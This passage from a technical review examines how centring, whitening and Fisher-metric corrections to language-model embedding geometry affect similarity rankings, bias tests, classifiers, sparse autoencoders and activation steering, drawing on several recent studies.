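Researchers can also judge a correction by whether it improves a task, such as ranking words by similarity, finding interpretable features or steering a model. The results depend heavily on the task. Whitening greatly improves word similarity rankings in the most anisotropic models, but it makes text classifiers less accurate. Few studies test subtracting the mean alone, so it is often unclear whether a new inner product was needed.

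### Similarity between words and sentences

In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) compared cosines in seven models before and after centring and whitening. They estimated each mean and covariance from up to 100,000 Wikipedia samples and added 0.001 to every eigenvalue. They correlated the cosines with human similarity ratings for word pairs (WordSim-353) and sentence pairs (STS-B).

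| Model | Average cosine, raw | Word pairs, raw → whitened | Sentence pairs, raw → whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.845 → 0.811 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
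| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.707 → 0.684 |

The largest gains are in GPT-2, where the raw vectors all point in nearly the same direction. But the average cosine doesn't reliably predict whether whitening will help. SimCSE-BERT has twice the average cosine of GloVe, yet whitening improved GloVe and made SimCSE-BERT worse on sentences. The SimCSE models were trained further to push different sentences apart. This training has plausibly already given each direction a useful weight, which whitening discards.

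In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) similarly found that whitening improved sentence similarity results for BERT and LLaMA but worsened them for OpenAI's embeddings and did not help several other fine-tuned models. They conjecture that whitening helps only models that have not been fine-tuned.

Neither study tested centring alone, but two earlier results bear on it. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean helped in GPT-2's final layer only when they also divided each coordinate by its standard deviation. Correcting GPT-2's inner products therefore seems to require some reweighting of directions, though perhaps not a full covariance matrix. In Yokoi and colleagues' test on GloVe, frequency-weighted whitening improved the STS-B score much more than frequency-weighted centring did.

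### Bias tests

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosines to look for social biases and other associations. One version takes names of flowers and insects, and for each name w computes

s(w) = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

The effect size is the average s for flowers minus the average s for insects, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the flower and insect names. Ono and colleagues ran ten standard tests on their seven models. Whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in 22 of the 70 cases, with 12 results losing significance and 10 gaining it. Eight of the 12 that lost significance came from tests of European-American and African-American names.

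A shared offset is unlikely to explain these changes. If every word vector is the sum of the same offset, with squared length M, and a deviation of length 1 at right angles to it, the cosine of two words is (M + the dot product of their deviations)/(M + 1). Subtracting one average cosine from another cancels the M in the numerator, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the M + 1. The effect size is therefore the same for any M, so centring alone would not change it. The changes Ono and colleagues found probably come mostly from the new weights on different directions, or from differences in how much of the offset each word vector contains.

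It is harder to tell whether the whitened results are more accurate. The best check is the two tests with uncontroversial expected answers, that flowers are more pleasant than insects and that musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons. These tests give six effects across GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, and four of them became significant only after whitening. In GPT-2, the effect for instruments and weapons changed from −0.87, which has the wrong sign, to 1.05. But in SimCSE-RoBERTa, the same effect fell from 1.47 to 0.15.

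The tests of racial bias have no such check, so a smaller effect after whitening is not evidence that a model is less biased. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting raw and whitened results together. They also note that they did not vary the reference corpus or the constant added to the eigenvalues, and that changing either could change the results.

### Classification and the case for leaving anisotropy alone

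Forooghi and colleagues also trained classifiers with no hidden layers on sentence embeddings from eight models. Over seven datasets, whitening reduced accuracy in 55 of 56 comparisons and raised it by 0.14 percentage points in the other. The average loss was 3 to 4 points for the four models with 768 dimensions, 7 for OpenAI's embeddings with 1,536, and 14 to 15 for the three LLaMA-based models with 4,096. For Llama 2, whitening made the variance much more even, raising IsoScore from near 0 to almost 1 on one of the datasets, but average accuracy over all seven fell from 81% to 66%.

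In principle, whitening should not reduce the accuracy a linear classifier can reach. The whitening matrix is invertible, so adjusting the classifier's weights could undo it, and any groups that a flat boundary separates remain separable. The difficulty is finding that boundary from a limited number of examples.

Suppose two classes lie at 3 and −3 along one direction, while the other 4,095 directions contain only noise with a variance of 0.001 each. Two examples are typically 2.9 apart if they belong to the same class and 6.6 apart if they don't. Whitening moves the classes to 1 and −1 and increases the noise variance to 1, so the typical distances become 90.50 and 90.52. The classes are still separable, but a classifier now has to find the one informative direction among 4,096 with the same variance. This supports a weaker form of Mickus and Attieh's argument that isotropy conflicts with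 clusters, in which whitening can make clusters harder to find but doesn't remove them.

Small samples probably account for much of the loss in the largest models. Forooghi and colleagues whiten each set of embeddings with its own covariance, and their datasets contain between 1,513 and 10,664 sentences. One dataset has 3,777 sentences, fewer than LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions. Whitening such a set this way makes all the sentences equally far apart, so the labelled ones can't help classify the rest. LLaMA's accuracy on this dataset fell from 90% to 61% after whitening.

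BERT has 768 dimensions, so the largest dataset provides about 14 sentences per dimension. BERT's accuracy on that dataset still fell from 81% to 79%, so a small loss seems to remain even with a reasonable sample. Estimating the covariance from a large separate corpus would show how much of the loss in the LLaMA models is avoidable.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders in pairs, one on raw activations and the other on centred and whitened ones. They converted the second autoencoder's output back to the original coordinates before measuring its error. The activations came from a middle layer of Pythia 160M and of Gemma 2 2B. They estimated the covariance from about 27 reference activations per dimension for Pythia and about 14 for Gemma.

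Some of the autoencoders were of the ReLU type, which discourages active features with a penalty on their total strength. Others were of the Top-K type, which keeps only a set number of features, here 80 or 160. The table shows averages over all settings for five measures from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders:

| Measure | ReLU, raw → whitened | Top-K, raw → whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.813 → 0.772 | 0.837 → 0.794 |
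| Next-token prediction preserved | 0.980 → 0.954 | 0.990 → 0.968 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 → 0.812 | 0.754 → 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 → 0.271 | 0.311 → 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 → 0.098 | 0.141 → 0.152 |

Sparse probing measures how accurately a single feature can classify texts. Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting 20 features removes an unwanted cue, such as gender in a profession classifier. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting 20 features linked to one class affects only that class.

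The most convincing gain was in sparse probing, which improved by about 0.05 in both types of autoencoder. The other two interpretability scores improved significantly only in the ReLU autoencoders. Sarawatula and Klindt report the last of these gains as 372%, but the starting score was only 0.021. On both of these scores, the whitened ReLU autoencoders still did worse than the Top-K autoencoders trained on raw activations.

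The ReLU gains may also come partly from a change in sparsity. The two autoencoders in a pair had the same penalty, but whitening changes the scale of the data, so they may have had different numbers of active features. In the Top-K autoencoders, which fix that number, the two gains are small or absent.

Sarawatula and Klindt did not train an autoencoder on activations that were only centred, but centring alone would probably have had little effect, because an autoencoder's bias terms can absorb a constant offset. The improvement in sparse probing is therefore reasonably good evidence that reweighting the directions helps.

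To explain this, they ran a two-dimensional simulation that mixed two sparse signals and scored every possible pair of feature directions. The sparsest solutions matched the true directions after whitening but not on the raw data. This fits the earlier result that whitening makes directions orthogonal when their weights are independent and have equal variance. The real autoencoders had 16,384 or 65,536 features in at most 2,304 dimensions, so their features could not all be orthogonal, and the explanation applies to them only loosely.

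However, whitening made reconstruction slightly worse. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that the whitened autoencoders used some of their capacity on directions that contain only noise.

### Choosing a direction for steering

In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations, and they can use a covariance matrix to choose it. Usually, they instead take the average activations for a concept and subtract the average for some comparison texts. The resulting direction also includes accidental differences between the two sets of texts, such as their topic.

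Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, remove some of these differences as follows:

1. Average the activations for each of several concepts, and take the mean of these averages as a common centre.
2. Subtract the centre from the target concept's average to get a displacement.
3. For each concept, compute the second-moment matrix of its activations around the centre.
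4. From the target's matrix, subtract r times the average matrix of the other concepts, and find the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
5. Project the displacement onto these k directions and use the result for steering.

The method keeps directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. Unlike whitening, it doesn't divide by variances, so it never gives huge weights to directions with almost no variance.

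They tested the method on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. On AxBench, a language model scores the steered text from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The method scored 0.36 to 0.47 higher than the plain difference between means. In a separate study of 296 responses, human raters ranked the five methods they saw in the same order as the language model did.

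The projection accounts for only part of the gain. Adding it to the displacement from the common centre raised scores by 0.17 to 0.19. The rest of the gain, roughly 0.2 to 0.3, came from using the common centre instead of a single comparison class. Tuning k and r separately for each concept, rather than using one setting for all, raised scores by 0.14 to 0.19, so with shared settings the projection would probably have scored little better on this benchmark than the common centre alone.

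The projection matters much more when the example texts are unbalanced. Xenos and colleagues took ten concepts and drew about 90% of the examples from a single cluster of topics. Without the projection, the steering direction was 32° from the topic direction and scored 0.31, compared with 0.57 for balanced examples. With the projection, the angle was 86° and the score was 0.54, compared with about 0.62 for balanced examples. The projection therefore raised the score by 0.23 for unbalanced examples, but by only about 0.05 for balanced ones.

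Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored higher on AxBench (0.97 to 1.05) than any steering method. The new method did better than prompting on the other three benchmarks, which covered truthfulness, personality traits and emotions.

Using the inverse covariance directly has been less successful. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) multiplied the difference between class means by the inverse of the covariance within each class. The resulting vector steered two models less effectively than the plain difference in every setting they tried. They suggest that a reliable estimate of the covariance would need many more samples, but they did not test this.

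Sample size is a plausible cause, since Pham and colleagues' standard setup uses 256 prompts for models with thousands of dimensions. After subtracting the two class means, the activations vary in at most 254 directions. The estimated variance is zero in all other directions, so the weights there would be infinite without the 0.0001 that Pham and colleagues add to the eigenvalues.

More data might not solve the problem, though, because the inverse covariance produces probe weights, which aren't necessarily a good displacement to add. Suppose the class means differ by (2, 1), and the two coordinates have variances of 4 and 0.25 within each class. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives (0.5, 4), which lies almost entirely along the low-variance coordinate. If we scale this vector to the same length as (2, 1), adding it moves an activation about twice as many standard deviations as adding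 (2, 1) would, so the result is less like the activations the model normally produces.

### Limiting the strength

Covariance can also determine how far to steer. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation h from a group with mean μ and covariance C is √((h − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(h − μ)), the length of h after centring and whitening. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) collects activations from prompts where the model already shows the desired behaviour, then sets a limit on this distance that 95% of those activations satisfy.

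To each token's activation h, they add the largest multiple α of an ordinary mean-difference vector v that keeps h + αv within the limit, which only requires solving a quadratic equation for α. If no multiple brings the activation within the limit, they choose the one that brings it closest. They first reduce the activations to their leading principal directions to avoid estimating a covariance matrix over all dimensions.

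One study compared four steering methods on seven datasets and six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In-distribution steering had the best average rank, 1.67. MERA, which uses a linear classifier to set when and how strongly to steer, averaged 1.93, and mean-difference steering at two fixed strengths averaged 2.52 and 3.07. MERA ranked slightly better than in-distribution steering on general-knowledge questions.

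Adapting the strength to each token seems clearly better than fixing it. The lead over MERA is smaller and harder to interpret, because the two methods also differ in how they choose directions and layers. Repeating the experiment with a limit based on Euclidean distance would show whether the covariance matters.

### Predicting the effect of a change

The pullback Fisher metric gives the most accurate quantitative predictions of any correction. For a small change δ in an activation, it estimates the divergence between the original and changed output probabilities as ½δᵀGδ, where G is the metric. Picozzi compared this estimate with the measured divergence in 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, using 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The estimate has no fitted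 constants, so the result confirms that the approximation holds for small changes in real models.

The metric can also reduce side effects. Suppose a step (δ₁, δ₂) raises some score by δ₁ + δ₂, we want to raise the score by 1, and G is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. The shortest Euclidean step is (0.5, 0.5), with a predicted divergence of 1.25. The step (0.1, 0.9) also raises the score by 1, but its predicted divergence is 0.45. In general, if q is the gradient of the score, the best step is proportional to G⁻¹q. Picozzi adds a small multiple of the identity to G before inverting it, because G can be degenerate.

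When Picozzi took many such steps in a row, recomputing the direction each time, the output changed 11 to 127 times less in total than with Euclidean steps that had the same effect on the target. The size of this advantage is useful to know, but some advantage was almost guaranteed, because the method minimises the predicted divergence, the prediction is accurate, and the test measures divergence.

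Tests on new prompts are more demanding. Picozzi computed one steering vector from four example prompts, using a metric averaged over four reference prompts, and applied the vector to eight unseen prompts in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. It shifted the average response in the intended direction in all 24 settings. On continuations of the reference prompts, it changed the output about 3 to 6 times less than Euclidean steering did. The metric came from these same prompts, however, so the side effects may not be smaller on unrelated text.

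Picozzi used a corrected inner product to make 30 edits to individual facts in GPT-2. Euclidean edits of equal effect changed the probabilities of other tokens about 10 times as much. Fine-tuning with the corrected inner product also better preserved a 70-million-parameter model's predictions on held-out prompts, but separate measurements of capability didn't support a broader claim. The main comparisons are with ordinary gradient steps, so they don't show whether a correction that takes less compute, such as whitening, would provide some of the same benefit.

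Picozzi finds that models agree more closely in their outputs than in their middle-layer activations. This is weaker evidence for a corrected inner product, because the output comparison uses distances between probability distributions, not the pullback metric on activations. The activation comparison uses raw cosines, so centring or whitening might close part of the gap in agreement.

Cavanagh and colleagues studied larger changes. They wrote 200 messages to a bank's chatbot, made 50 variants of each by replacing one token, and measured how much each replacement changed the model's next-token probabilities. They then compared how well different distances between input embeddings ranked the variants by this effect.

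| Distance from the original message | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Fisher, at the original only | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Fisher, average of original and variant | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Fisher, along the path between them | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The figures are rank correlations with the measured change. The metric at the original message hardly improved on Euclidean distance in Qwen, presumably because replacing a token is too large a change for a local approximation. Following the path between the two messages works much better, but it requires several derivative calculations per variant. Cavanagh and colleagues point out that running the model once on the variant would give the true answer with less computation.

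Steering with the metric also takes a lot of computation. Picozzi avoids storing G and only multiplies vectors by it. Each multiplication takes one forward and one backward derivative pass through the later layers. With the damping term set at 1% of G's largest eigenvalue, 85 multiplications are enough for a precise solution, whatever the model's width. The full calculation ran on one GPU for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but a 6.9-billion-parameter model needed the CPU. A whitening matrix, by contrast, is computed once per layer and works for every prompt.
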